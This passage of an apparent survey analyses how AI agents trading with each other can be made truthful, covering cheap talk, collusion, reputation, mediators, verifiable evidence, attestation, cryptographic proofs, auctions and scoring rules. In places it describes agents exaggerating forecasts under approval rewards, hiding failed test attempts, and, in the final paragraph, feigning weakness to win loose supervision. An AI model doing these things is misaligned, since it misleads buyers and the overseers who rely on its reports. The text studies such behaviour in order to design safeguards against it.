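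Adding a competing agent that prefers small orders can fix this if both agents also care somewhat about the buyer getting the order right. When the condition holds, the second agent has a reason to expose the first. If neither agent cared about the buyer's success, their payoffs could average out to a constant, and the result would guarantee nothing.

#### How plausible the condition is

Collina and colleagues tested whether averages of misaligned models can approximate a user's judgments. In one test, a language model scored 1,000 moral scenarios using one prompt to represent the user and 100 rewordings of it to represent providers. The best weighted average had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single rewording. With real people's average movie ratings as the target, the reduction was about 71 percent. An unweighted average did worse than the best single model on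 the movie ratings, but the theorem requires only that suitable weights exist, not that anyone knows them. Combinations of nine language models also matched individual Americans' survey answers better than the best single model did.

These tests measure average error, whereas the theorem limits the largest gap over all actions and states. A low average can hide a large gap in a few cases. The researchers also computed equilibria for small games with up to six providers. The user's payoff never fell below the guaranteed level and was usually above it, and adding a second provider raised it significantly in most cases.

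Another argument for the condition is that developers may all aim at the user's interests and miss in random directions, so that their errors cancel. Under Collina and colleagues' formula, 1,659 models would be enough to guarantee a gap of at most 0.05 with 95 percent probability when there are ten actions and ten states. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the formula requires independent errors, and models trained on much the same text probably share many of their errors.

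#### Paying a rival to keep quiet

Even in equilibrium, several providers may gain by changing their behavior together. In the example of the warehouse that is full 30 percent of the time, suppose two providers each earn 1 when the buyer orders correctly. The first also earns 4 from any large order, and the second earns 1 from any small one. Weights of 1/5 and 4/5 satisfy the condition, apart from a change of scale, so competition should reveal the truth to the buyer.

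If both instead adopt the misleading rule, the first provider's average payoff rises from 2.2 to 3.1 and the second's falls from 1.7 to 1.1. The first can pay the second 0.75 to do so, which leaves both better off. The buyer goes from always ordering correctly to ordering correctly 70 percent of the time, the same as with no advice. A company that owned both providers wouldn't need the payment. Yachbes and Tardos cite work by Gentzkow and Kamenica that identifies conditions under which competing senders reveal at least as much as colluding ones, but to rely on that result, a user would need to know that the providers are competing.

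### When a sender keeps its word

A sender that will meet the same receiver again has something to lose by lying. Suppose the buyer believes the supplier's agent until it discovers a lie, and ignores it forever afterward. Let g be the one-time gain from a lie, v the value per round of being believed, and δ the *discount factor*, which is how much a payoff in the next round counts relative to one now. It also covers the chance that there will be no next round. Honesty pays if

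g ≤ δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ g/(g + v).

If a lie gains 1 and being believed is worth 0.2 a round, δ must be at least 1/1.2, or 5/6, for the supplier to stay truthful. If δ is just the chance of another round, the supplier expects five more rounds at that threshold, and being believed in all of them is worth 1, the same as the gain from lying.

The stock example is less demanding. With a bias of 0.12, the supplier gains 0.0144 from a lie that secures its ideal order. If the two agents fall back on the messages "low" and "high" after a lie, the supplier loses 0.0352 a round, so exactly truthful messages can be an equilibrium once δ reaches 0.29. With a bias of 0.3, the agents fall back on babbling, and δ must reach 0.52.

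These results require the buyer to eventually find out about lies. If it discovers only half of them, the threshold in the first example rises from 5/6 to 10/11. Truthful messaging can also fail when the agents know which round is last, because a lie in that round can't be punished later. If babbling is the only equilibrium of a single round, messages in the last round carry no information. The sender then has no future trust to protect in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

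Repetition also helps senders collude. The chair and table agents would each gain b²/4 by breaking their deal once but then lose b²/2 in every later round, so a discount factor of 1/3 is enough to sustain the deal.

#### Reputations that mislead

Stakes usually vary from round to round. A supplier's agent that values future trust at 1 will be honest until it reaches an order where a lie gains it more than 1. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Joel Sobel models a receiver who doesn't know whether the sender is a friend with the same interests or an enemy with opposite ones. The enemy tells the truth to build credibility, then lies when enough is at stake. A long record of honesty on small orders is therefore weak evidence that an agent will be honest about a large one.

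Reputation can also make a well-meaning sender less truthful, as Stephen Morris showed in *Political Correctness* (2001). Suppose half of supplier agents are honest, the other half always report a full warehouse, and warehouses are full half the time. A buyer who hears "full" and cannot yet verify it should lower the probability that the agent is honest from 1/2 to 1/3. An honest agent with a full warehouse may then report "short" to protect its reputation, even though it wants what the buyer wants. Morris finds that if future influence matters enough compared with the current decision, the current advice carries no information.

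#### Agents that operators can copy, rename or retrain

The threat to stop believing an agent works only if the agent can't escape its record. If its operator can give it a new name, and buyers trust new names as readily as old ones, the agent loses nothing by lying. Buyers could ignore each new name for a number of rounds, but honest newcomers would have to wait just as long. In the first example, with a discount factor of 0.9, buyers would have to ignore a new name for eight rounds to make lying unprofitable. Even if the agent valued the future as much as the present, they would have to ignore it for five.

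Suppose ten copies of an agent serve ten buyers, share a single reputation and care about their combined payoff. A lie by one copy then puts ten times as much future trust at risk, and the threshold for honesty falls from 5/6 to 1/3. But all ten could lie in the same round, before any buyer finds out, which raises the threshold back to 5/6. Unless buyers share what they learn, for instance through a platform's ratings, a copy that lies risks only its own buyer's trust.

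Retraining can change an agent without changing its name. If an agent has a 10 percent chance of being replaced each round and places no value on its successor's payoff, its effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.81, which is too low for honesty in the first example. Training that rewards a model only for the current conversation may give it no reason to protect later ones. The company behind the agent has a lasting interest in being believed, so the argument is more convincing when the reputation belongs to the company and the agent acts to serve the company's long-run profit.

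### A mediator that adds noise

A third party can help even if it knows nothing about the stock and has no power over the order. Goltsman and colleagues let the sender report privately to a mediator, which then recommends an action that the receiver is free to ignore. For biases up to ½, they prove that the receiver's loss can't be lower than

b(1 − b)/3,

and that a suitable mediator achieves this. At a bias of 0.3, a single direct message carries no information and the buyer loses 0.0833. A mediator cuts this to 0.07.

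Under the best rule at that bias, the mediator recommends an order of 0.3 if the supplier reports a stock below 0.133. If the supplier reports more, the mediator recommends 0.567 with probability 0.865 and 0.3 otherwise. A supplier with a stock of 0.133 wants an order of 0.433, halfway between the two recommendations. Suppliers with less stock prefer 0.3 and those with more prefer 0.567, so none of them gains by lying.

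Without the random part, the buyer would infer from a recommendation of 0.3 that the stock was below 0.133, and would order only 0.067. Low-stock suppliers would then claim to have more. With the random part, nearly half of the 0.3 recommendations are for suppliers with plenty of stock, and the average stock across all the 0.3 recommendations is exactly 0.3. The buyer is therefore willing to follow the recommendation, and a supplier can admit to low stock without getting a tiny order.

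The gain is modest and depends on the bias. The table gives the buyer's expected loss. In the last column, the buyer binds itself to accept any order up to 1 − b that the supplier chooses. Goltsman and colleagues show that this is the best binding rule for biases up to ½.

| Bias b | One direct message | Mediator | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0132 | 0.0128 | 0.0015 |
| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0352 | 0.0121 |
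| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0293 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0540 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | 0.0747 |
| 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

Two agents can sometimes replace the mediator with a longer conversation. In a construction by Krishna and Morgan, they exchange simultaneous messages to produce a random result that neither controls, and this result determines whether the sender says more. For biases up to 1/8, two rounds of such talk do as well as the best mediator. For biases between 1/8 and 1/2, no conversation of fixed length can match the best mediator, but longer talk can still convey some information up to a bias of about 0.354. At a bias of 0.3, for example, a conversation can be informative even though a single message cannot.

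Both sides have to trust the mediator. If it leaks the supplier's reports, the buyer will cut the order whenever the stock is actually low, and suppliers will stop reporting low stock. If it favors the supplier and always recommends 0.567, the recommendation carries no information and the buyer goes back to ordering 0.5. Even a mediator that shares the buyer's interests is unsuitable, because it would prefer to pass on the supplier's true report without adding noise. The mediator therefore needs the ability to commit to a rule, which the sender and receiver lack. For two AI agents, a few lines of code with a random number generator could serve as the mediator, provided that both sides can inspect the code and neither can alter it or read the reports.

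## Messages that can be proved

A supplier that takes payment up front always wants a larger order, so its unverifiable messages carry no information. The same supplier may reveal everything it knows if it can attach evidence. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) show why.

In *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024), a message is a set of states that must include the true one. A supplier with a stock of 0.6 can prove "exactly 0.6" or "at least 0.5", or stay silent, but it cannot prove "at least 0.7". Similarly, an agent can fail a skill test on purpose but cannot pass one beyond its ability.

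### How silence unravels

Suppose every supplier has a signed meter reading of its stock and can show it for free. If they all stayed silent, the buyer would order the average stock, 0.5, from each. Suppliers with more than 0.5 would then show their readings to get larger orders. The silent suppliers now have 0.25 on average, so the buyer cuts its order from each of them to 0.25, and those with more than that show their readings too. The order from silent suppliers drops to 0.125, then 0.0625, and so on toward zero. In equilibrium, every supplier with any stock shows its reading. Economists call this *unraveling*.

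Vague proofs also unravel, because if suppliers with different stocks all prove "at least 0.5", the buyer orders their average stock, and the supplier with the most does better by proving its exact figure. The same argument holds if the supplier wants an order only slightly larger than the buyer does, since it still prefers an order equal to its stock to any smaller one. When evidence is free, both sides therefore get the same payoffs as they would if truthful messages were enforced.

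Unraveling has four requirements. The buyer must know that the evidence exists, showing it must be free, the buyer must know whether the supplier wants a larger or smaller order, and the buyer must treat silence as bad news. A credulous buyer doesn't meet the last requirement. If it keeps ordering 0.5 after silence, every supplier with less than that stays silent, and the buyer orders twice what those suppliers have on average. The other three requirements can fail even when the buyer reasons perfectly.

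### When the evidence may not exist

Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) considers senders that may have no evidence and cannot prove they have none. Suppose a share q of suppliers have no stock reading. The others show theirs only if their stock is above some cutoff τ.

A supplier exactly at the cutoff must do equally well by showing its reading or staying silent, so the buyer's order after silence must also be τ. The silent suppliers are of two kinds. A share q of all suppliers have no reading, and their stock averages ½. A share (1 − q)τ are hiding a reading, and their stock averages τ/2. The buyer orders the average over both:

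τ = [q · ½ + (1 − q)τ · τ/2] / [q + (1 − q)τ].

This rearranges to (1 − q)τ² + 2qτ − q = 0, which has the positive solution

τ = √q / (1 + √q).

If half the suppliers have readings, those with a stock below 0.414 withhold them. If 90 percent do, the cutoff is 0.240.

| Suppliers with a reading | Cutoff for showing it | Silent suppliers that are hiding one | Buyer's loss | Buyer's loss if suppliers had to show every reading |
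|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.414 | 29% | 0.0572 | 0.0417 |
| 90% | 0.240 | 68% | 0.0192 | 0.0083 |
| 99% | 0.091 | 90% | 0.0028 | 0.0008 |

Because the formula depends on the square root of q, a few suppliers without readings allow a much larger group to hide low stocks. Even when only 1 percent of suppliers lack a reading, those with the lowest 9 percent of stocks can withhold theirs and pass as suppliers without one. Suppliers whose meters really are broken get smaller orders as a result. When 10 percent of suppliers lack readings, each of them gets an order of 0.24, although their stock averages 0.5.

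The buyer might consider committing in advance to a harsher response to silence. That would bring out more readings, but it would also make the orders from suppliers without readings even less accurate. If the buyer orders s after silence, its expected loss is

q[1/12 + (½ − s)²] + (1 − q)s³/3.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the same equation as before, so the best order to commit to is the one the buyer would place without commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) cites a series of papers, beginning in 2004, that identify when a receiver of evidence gains nothing from commitment. Under cheap talk, by contrast, a binding rule can cut the buyer's loss substantially.

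### When proof has a price

Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), assumed that every sender has evidence but must pay to disclose it. Suppose showing a reading costs a supplier c, measured in the same units as the order. At the cutoff, showing it yields τ − c. Silence yields τ/2, the average stock of the suppliers below the cutoff. Setting the two equal gives

τ = 2c.

At a cost of 0.05, suppliers with a stock below 0.1 stay silent. At 0.5 or more, all of them do.

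In this example, only the buyer benefits from the evidence. Its orders average 0.5 however many suppliers prove their stock, so suppliers as a group pay for proof without getting larger orders. At a cost of 0.1, four fifths of them pay, an average of 0.08 per supplier, while the buyer's loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.0007. Before learning their stock, the suppliers would prefer to have no meters unless the buyer shared its gain. Commitment does help the buyer here. If the buyer promised to order nothing after silence, suppliers with stocks between c and 2c would also prove their stock, and the buyer's remaining loss would halve.

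Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat both cases as one by giving each sender a private cost of disclosure, which is infinite for a sender without evidence. They also give a formula that combines a share of senders without evidence with a fixed cost for the rest. For a uniform stock it is

q(½ − τ + c) = (1 − q)(τ²/2 − cτ).

If 10 percent of suppliers lack a reading and showing one costs 0.05, the cutoff rises to 0.294.

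Unraveling can still occur when proof is costly. Bertomeu and colleagues show that full disclosure is an equilibrium exactly when proof never costs more than the value it proves. For example, if the cost of showing a reading were a quarter of the stock it proved, every supplier would show it. Costs can also leave several equilibria. In one of their examples, with a mix of two kinds of firm and a cost of 3, the market might value a silent firm at about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8, and each valuation would be consistent with the set of firms that then stayed silent.

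### Senders that gain from vagueness

Now suppose half the suppliers want the largest possible order and the other half, short of staff, want the smallest. The buyer cannot tell the two groups apart and orders 0.5 after silence. The first group hides stocks below 0.5 and the second hides stocks above 0.5. Half of all suppliers therefore stay silent, and their stocks average 0.5, so the buyer's order is correct. This could easily happen with AI agents, whose aims may depend on instructions the buyer has never seen.

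The unraveling argument also rests on the assumption that slightly better news brings a slightly larger order. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) studies receivers that choose among a few actions. In its example, a product's quality is uniform between 0 and 1. The buyer wants the product if its expected quality is at least ½, and will add an extra if expected quality is at least ¾. Suppose the seller profits only from selling both.

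Full disclosure is an equilibrium in which the seller sells both a quarter of the time. In another equilibrium, the seller proves "at least ½" whenever that is true. Quality averages ¾ when the seller sends this message, which is just enough for the buyer to take both, so the seller sells both half the time. A seller with a quality of 0.9 has no reason to prove more, because it already sells both.

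The pooled states do not have to be adjacent. If the seller earns half as much from the product alone, then in its best equilibrium it sells both when quality is above 0.6875 or between 0.25 and 0.3125. Some low-quality products are thus sold under the same true message as the best ones.

Evidence does rule out some forms of deception. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) shows that an outcome the sender would choose under commitment can be an equilibrium without commitment only if it involves no random draw. So the misleading rule in the earlier example, where the supplier's agent sometimes reported "full" at random when the warehouse wasn't, fails because a supplier with a full warehouse would prove it.

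A sender may gain more by proving part of what it knows than by proving all of it. Suppose a buyer's agent can prove how much its user values some goods before the seller names a price. If it proves the exact value, the seller charges that amount and the buyer gains nothing. If it proves nothing and values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the seller charges 0.5, and the average gains are 0.125 for the buyer and 0.25 for the seller. The agent could instead prove only that the value lies between ½ and 1, or between ¼ and ½, and so on downward. The seller's best price is then the bottom of the range, so every buyer accepts, and the average gains rise to 0.167 for the buyer and 0.333 for the seller.

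Ali and colleagues generalize from cases like this one. If a sender never gains from full disclosure and two other conditions hold, nearly every outcome the sender could reach by committing to a disclosure rule can also arise in equilibrium without commitment. Some of these outcomes are worse for the sender than having no evidence.

### What software agents can prove

#### Signed records and logs

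An agent can sign its messages with a secret key and keep a log of what it does. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) lists what the parts of such a log can show. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, shows that the file matches the version someone recorded. A signature shows which key signed the file, and an outside timestamp shows that it existed by a certain time. None of these shows that the contents are true. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise notes that a signed record of an action doesn't prove that the action happened, only that the signer committed to the record's accuracy.

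If the supplier's agent signs the statement "500 units", the message is still cheap talk, apart from any penalty that the signature makes easier to impose. A reading signed by the meter is better evidence, but only if the supplier cannot access the meter's key or move the meter to a warehouse with more stock. A computer can hash and sign a record in less than a millisecond. The larger drawbacks are the work of protecting the keys and storing the records, and the exposure of private data.

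A log can also be true but selective. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) models a hedge fund that can hide the early part of its trading record because investors don't know when trading began. Suppose its weekly results, oldest first, are bad, bad, good, good, bad, good, good. The full record has one more good week than bad, but if the fund leaves out the first two weeks, the record has three more. Investors can't rule out earlier losses however long a record the fund shows, so they discount what they see.

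Numbering the entries from a publicly recorded start would expose the gap. Brömme also proposes measuring a log's coverage, the share of expected events that it contains. The expected number must come from an independent source, such as a payment service's count of transactions, because a total taken from the log itself would leave out the missing events too. The buyer can use such a count to confirm that the evidence exists, which is the first requirement for unraveling, but not to rule out events outside the system.

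The same problem arises when an agent decides which evidence to create. If it has a 20 percent chance of passing a test by luck and tries ten times in private, it has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one pass to show. An independent record of the attempts would prevent it from hiding the failures.

#### Attested software

*Remote attestation* shows which software a machine has loaded. A protected part of the hardware measures the software at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Agents can include the signed result in their messages. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes Omega, a system in which agents send each other a fingerprint of their full software configuration so each can check the others before working with them.

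Attestation can provide some of the commitment that cheap talk lacks. If the attested program is a short script that copies the meter's reading into a message, the buyer knows how it will report. If the program is a language model, the buyer learns which model it is and perhaps what instructions it has. That may reveal the model's bias, but the buyer still can't be sure what it will say about this warehouse.

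The buyer must still trust the manufacturer and the hardware. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) adds that an attested agent can acquire new tools without anyone noticing.

Estimates differ on how much protected hardware slows language models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that it lowered throughput by about 1 to 3 percent with well-configured software and by 30 to 40 percent with standard software. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) used an older chip rented from Google's cloud and found that a model handled 11.5 to 20.2 percent more requests under sustained load when the protection was off. Neither benchmark tested whether the protection would withstand an attack.

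#### Proofs of computation

A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust the chip's manufacturer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how a provider publishes a commitment to its model, a fingerprint that prevents it from switching models later. The provider then attaches to each answer a proof that this model produced it from the given input. Anyone can check the proof in milliseconds to seconds, but producing it takes much longer. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (pieces of text), or about 0.39 seconds per token.

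Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times 40 to 64 times shorter per parameter and token, or roughly 0.02 seconds per token for a model with 32 billion parameters. Part of the gain comes from a better chip, and *Sable* does not yet keep the model's weights secret. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM, but it gives up the full cryptographic guarantee and relies on weaker assumptions.

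Proofs are harder for commercial models because the provider wants to hide the weights and the instructions. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents a proof that covers the model, its hidden prompt and its numerical precision. For a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, the proof took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. The default settings are designed to catch a provider that replaces the whole model with a cheaper one, and they tolerate errors in just under half of the computation. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

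None of these proofs shows how full the warehouse is. A supplier can prove that its model answered "full" when given a reading of 0.9, but the reading may be false. Song explicitly says that the proof doesn't cover whether the outputs of outside tools are true. The provider can also try different random seeds of its own until it gets an answer it likes, then prove that one.

#### Proving a fact without showing the evidence

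*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) defines a *zero-knowledge proof* as a way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A supplier could use one to prove that a signed reading is at least 0.5 without showing the reading.

The buyer can still draw conclusions from which statement the supplier chooses to prove. If larger proven stocks bring larger orders, a buyer who sees a proof of "at least 0.5" will assume that the stock is only 0.5, since a supplier with more would have proved more. A supplier with 0.6 therefore has to prove 0.6, and unraveling reveals the number that the cryptography was supposed to hide. The number stays private only when the buyer has no use for more detail, for instance because it just needs to know whether the supplier can fill an order for 0.5.

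Zero-knowledge proofs can also make hidden commitments credible. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) recounts how Goethe gave his lawyer a secret minimum price for the right to publish a poem. The lawyer leaked it to the publisher, who could then bid exactly that amount. The paper shows how someone in Goethe's position could, without a lawyer, commit to a hidden rule, prove that it has the promised properties and later prove that the outcome follows from it.

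### When one proof exposes too much

Proving one fact may reveal another that the sender needs to hide. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack.

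Suppose the territory is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 if they fight. Country 2 wins with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and country 1 thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it is strong. Country 1 then offers 0.2, which a weak opponent accepts. A strong opponent fights, because war is worth 0.7 to it, and country 1 gets only 0.1.

If a strong country 2 admitted inspectors, country 1 would raise its offer to 0.7, which is what country 2 expects to get from war. Country 2 would gain nothing from the higher offer and would lose from the attack on its weak point. So it keeps the inspectors out and the war goes ahead, although both sides could do better.

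DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional on the other side's commitment. Country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has already committed to offer a strong opponent 0.75 and not to attack the weak point. Country 2 then gets 0.75 instead of 0.7, and country 1 gets 0.25 instead of 0.1.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's general model, each player submits a device that reads the other players' devices before deciding what to disclose and how to act. The devices disclose private information only to devices that match the agreed design, and they punish any player who submits something else. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what that player could secure against such punishment. This includes efficient outcomes that are impossible when players can lie about their private information.

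Requiring an exact match would block cooperation between differently written programs, so the paper also gives a version in which each program simulates the others and cooperates if they do. To keep the simulations from calling each other forever, each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. A cheater can exploit this, but it gains at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2 percent of that payoff when ε is 0.01.

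Sharing code has practical obstacles. An agent must show that the code it shares is the code it runs, and attestation could help with this. The code may also contain the information the agent wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest having copies of the agents inspect each other inside a secure box, which deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical.

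An agent would learn little from another agent's neural network weights, even if it could see them. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by having language models write their strategies as source code and revise them after reading each other's. The method worked in simple coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, but the agents had no secrets to protect, so the experiments did not test conditional disclosure.

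If country 1's device runs a short program, a zero-knowledge proof might show that the device will never order an attack, without revealing the rest of the code. A proof about a language model could establish which weights are running, but someone would still have to show that a model with those weights will keep its promise.

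## Reward schemes that make truth the best reply

When an agent has no evidence to show, or showing it costs too much, the operator of a marketplace can still base payments and decisions on the agent's reports. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if truthful reporting is each agent's best choice under its rules. The strongest version requires this to hold whatever the other agents do, while a weaker version requires it only when the others are truthful too.

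### What the revelation principle promises

Designers can limit their search to truthful mechanisms because of a theorem called the *revelation principle*. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, even one in which agents bluff, there is another mechanism that asks the agents directly for their private information, leads to the same outcomes, and has truthful answers as an equilibrium.

The proof constructs this mechanism, which takes each agent's report, computes what an agent with that information would have done under the old rules, and takes that action on the agent's behalf. An agent that could gain by lying to the new mechanism could also have gained under the old rules by acting as though its information were different. The old strategies were an equilibrium, so no such gain exists.

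In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. If there are two bidders, and their values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, each bids half its value in equilibrium. In the truthful version, bidders report their values and the mechanism enters half of each report as a bid. If the other bidder is truthful, a bidder with a value of 0.8 that reports r wins with probability r and pays r/2 when it wins, so it earns r(0.8 − r/2) on average. That is 0.32 if it reports the truth and 0.30 if it reports 0.6 or 1.

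The theorem guarantees truthful versions only of outcomes that some mechanism already reaches. In the earlier example, the buyer binds itself to accept any order up to 1 − b. In the truthful version, at a bias of 0.12, the buyer orders 0.12 more than the stock the supplier reports, up to 0.88. The supplier has no reason to lie, but the buyer still loses 0.0121 on average because the supplier gets the same inflated orders as before.

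Truth may also be only one of several equilibria. To use the construction, the designer must know the agents' beliefs and payoffs and be able to compute the equilibrium. As Dube points out in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026), it also needs a trusted party to run the rules, and messages that can carry everything an agent knows. Finally, the agents have to play an equilibrium. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, Crawford (2015) instead assumes that traders reason only a limited number of steps about each other, and the revelation principle fails for them.

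If the theorem does apply, the designer loses nothing by asking for the truth. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) proves the stronger result that reports are as useful as possible for every later decision only if each agent reports what it observed, or a fixed one-to-one relabeling of it.

### Fees that cancel a bias

Payments can make new outcomes reachable. In the stock example with squared losses, suppose the marketplace charges the supplier 2b for each unit ordered, where one unit is a full warehouse. If the buyer orders whatever the supplier reports, the supplier wants the order a that maximizes

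−(a − θ − b)² − 2ba,

and the maximum lies exactly at a = θ. With a bias of 0.12 and a stock of 0.5, an honest report costs the supplier 0.0144 because the order is too low, plus 0.12 in fees, or 0.1344 in total. Claiming 0.62 brings the ideal order but costs 0.1488 in fees.

The marketplace can refund the average fee, 0.12, as a fixed sum. The supplier then loses 0.0144 on average and the buyer loses nothing, just as under enforced truth. But the operator has to know the supplier's bias. If the bias were really 0.05, the supplier would respond to the same fee by reporting 0.07 less than it has.

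A fee can also remove the incentive to lie in the example with a full or short warehouse and payment up front. Getting a large order instead of a small one is worth 2 to a full supplier and 1 to a short one, so any fee between 1 and 2 on large orders makes both truthful. Unlike a fine for failed delivery, this fee doesn't require anyone to observe the delivery. It works because the full supplier gains more from a large order. If the short supplier gained more, any fee high enough to stop it from lying would also lead the full supplier to claim it was short.

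### Truthful bids in a second-price auction

In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Truthful bidding is best for each bidder even if the operator knows nothing about the bidders, because a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what it pays.

Suppose the highest bidder wins a delivery slot and pays the highest rival bid, and a buyer's agent values the slot at 30. If the highest rival bid is 25, any bid above 25 wins and gains 5, while lower bids gain nothing. If it is 33, only bids above 33 win, and they lose 3. Bidding the true value of 30 does as well as any other bid in both cases. If the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50, a bid of b (up to 50) gains (30b − b²/2)/50 on average, which is 9 for a bid of 30 and 8.75 for a bid of 25 or 35.

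Language models don't always find this strategy. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had four older models bid with values of up to $49. On average they bid too low, by between $0.50 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and $5.30 (Gemma 3 27B). Many seemed to bid as if the winner paid its own bid. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value about two thirds of the time, whether the winner paid its own bid or the second-highest.

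The errors shrank to between $0.10 and $1.20 when the price rose in steps and the models only had to decide whether to stay in or leave. Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose models that still made mistakes, and found that more capable ones were already close to truthful. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the reasoning model GPT-5-mini bid its value, while people in earlier experiments tended to bid too high. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two models 30 times each. One bid its exact value every time, and the other did so only once, though the rest of its bids were close.

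### Scoring a forecast

If the truth comes out later, the operator can pay for accuracy. Suppose a supplier's agent thinks a delivery has a 70 percent chance of arriving on time. The *Brier score* penalizes the squared gap between the probability it reports, r, and the outcome, which is 1 for on time and 0 for late. If the agent's real probability is p, it expects a penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²,

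which is smallest when r = p. An honest report of 0.7 costs 0.21 on average, and a report of 0.5 or 0.9 costs 0.25.

A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if the true probability is always the single best report. A rule that penalizes the gap between the report and the outcome, instead of the squared gap, is not strictly proper. If the true probability is 0.7, the average penalty under that rule is 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1, so the agent would claim to be certain.

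### When the forecaster cares about the decision

Suppose the buyer places an order only if the supplier's agent reports a probability of at least 0.8, and the order is worth s to the supplier, in the same units as the score. If the agent believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.8 adds 0.01 to its expected penalty, so it will exaggerate whenever s is above 0.01.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem is general. Once an agent wants approval for its own sake, a strictly proper score stops being strictly proper if the chance of approval depends on the report in any way. Suppose the agent's true probability is p and it gives approval a weight of s relative to its score. If the chance of approval equals the report, the agent's best report under the Brier score is p + s/2. If approval instead requires a report at or above a fixed threshold,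 every agent whose true probability is less than √s below the threshold will exaggerate to reach it. For example, if s is 0.04 and the threshold is 0.8, a report of 0.8 could come from an agent with any true probability between 0.6 and 0.8.

A buyer that knows s can allow for this by raising the threshold to 1. Agents with a true probability of at least 0.8 then claim certainty, while the rest would lose more by doing so than they would gain from an order. The buyer makes the right decisions, although every report that leads to an order is exaggerated unless the agent really is certain. Lovén and colleagues find that a sharp threshold is the overseer's best rule as long as the upper limit on reports leaves room for the required inflation. A better approval rule therefore won't restore honest reports.

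The agent doesn't need to plan this. For one broad class of policies, the paper proves that gradient-based training with these rewards moves a model away from honest reports. Experiments with three families of open-weight models confirmed the paper's predictions. Detecting an exaggeration of size Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² observations, so an exaggeration of 0.1 might take about a hundred observations to detect and one of 0.01 about ten thousand.

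Giving the score more weight reduces exaggeration. If the penalty is 100 times larger, only agents within 0.02 of the threshold exaggerate, instead of those within 0.2. The buyer could also get the forecast from a separate agent that gains nothing from the order.

Another difficulty arises when the buyer's decision determines which forecast it can check. Suppose an agent forecasts the reliability of two suppliers, and the buyer learns the outcome only for the one it picks. The agent can then steer the buyer toward the supplier whose forecast will score better. Lovén and colleagues describe a fix that Chen and others proposed in 2014. The buyer commits to picking each supplier with some minimum probability and divides the score for the chosen supplier's forecast by the probability of picking that supplier. If it picks the less promising supplier 5 percent of the time, it multiplies the score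 for that supplier's forecast by 20. On average, each forecast then earns the same score however often the buyer picks that supplier, but the buyer has to pick the supplier that looks worse one time in twenty. The fix also doesn't help if the agent cares which supplier the buyer picks.

### Agents with unknown aims and abilities

A designer may not know what an AI agent wants, what it can do, or what it knows. Bergemann and colleagues put all three unknowns into one model. The agent reports on itself, and the mechanism recommends how to act and sets the rewards. The agent then learns something about the state and acts. The designer therefore needs *honesty* in the report and *obedience* to the recommendation, and must also deter the agent from lying and then disobeying. For instance, an agent might pretend to be weak to get loose supervision and then use its full abilities.

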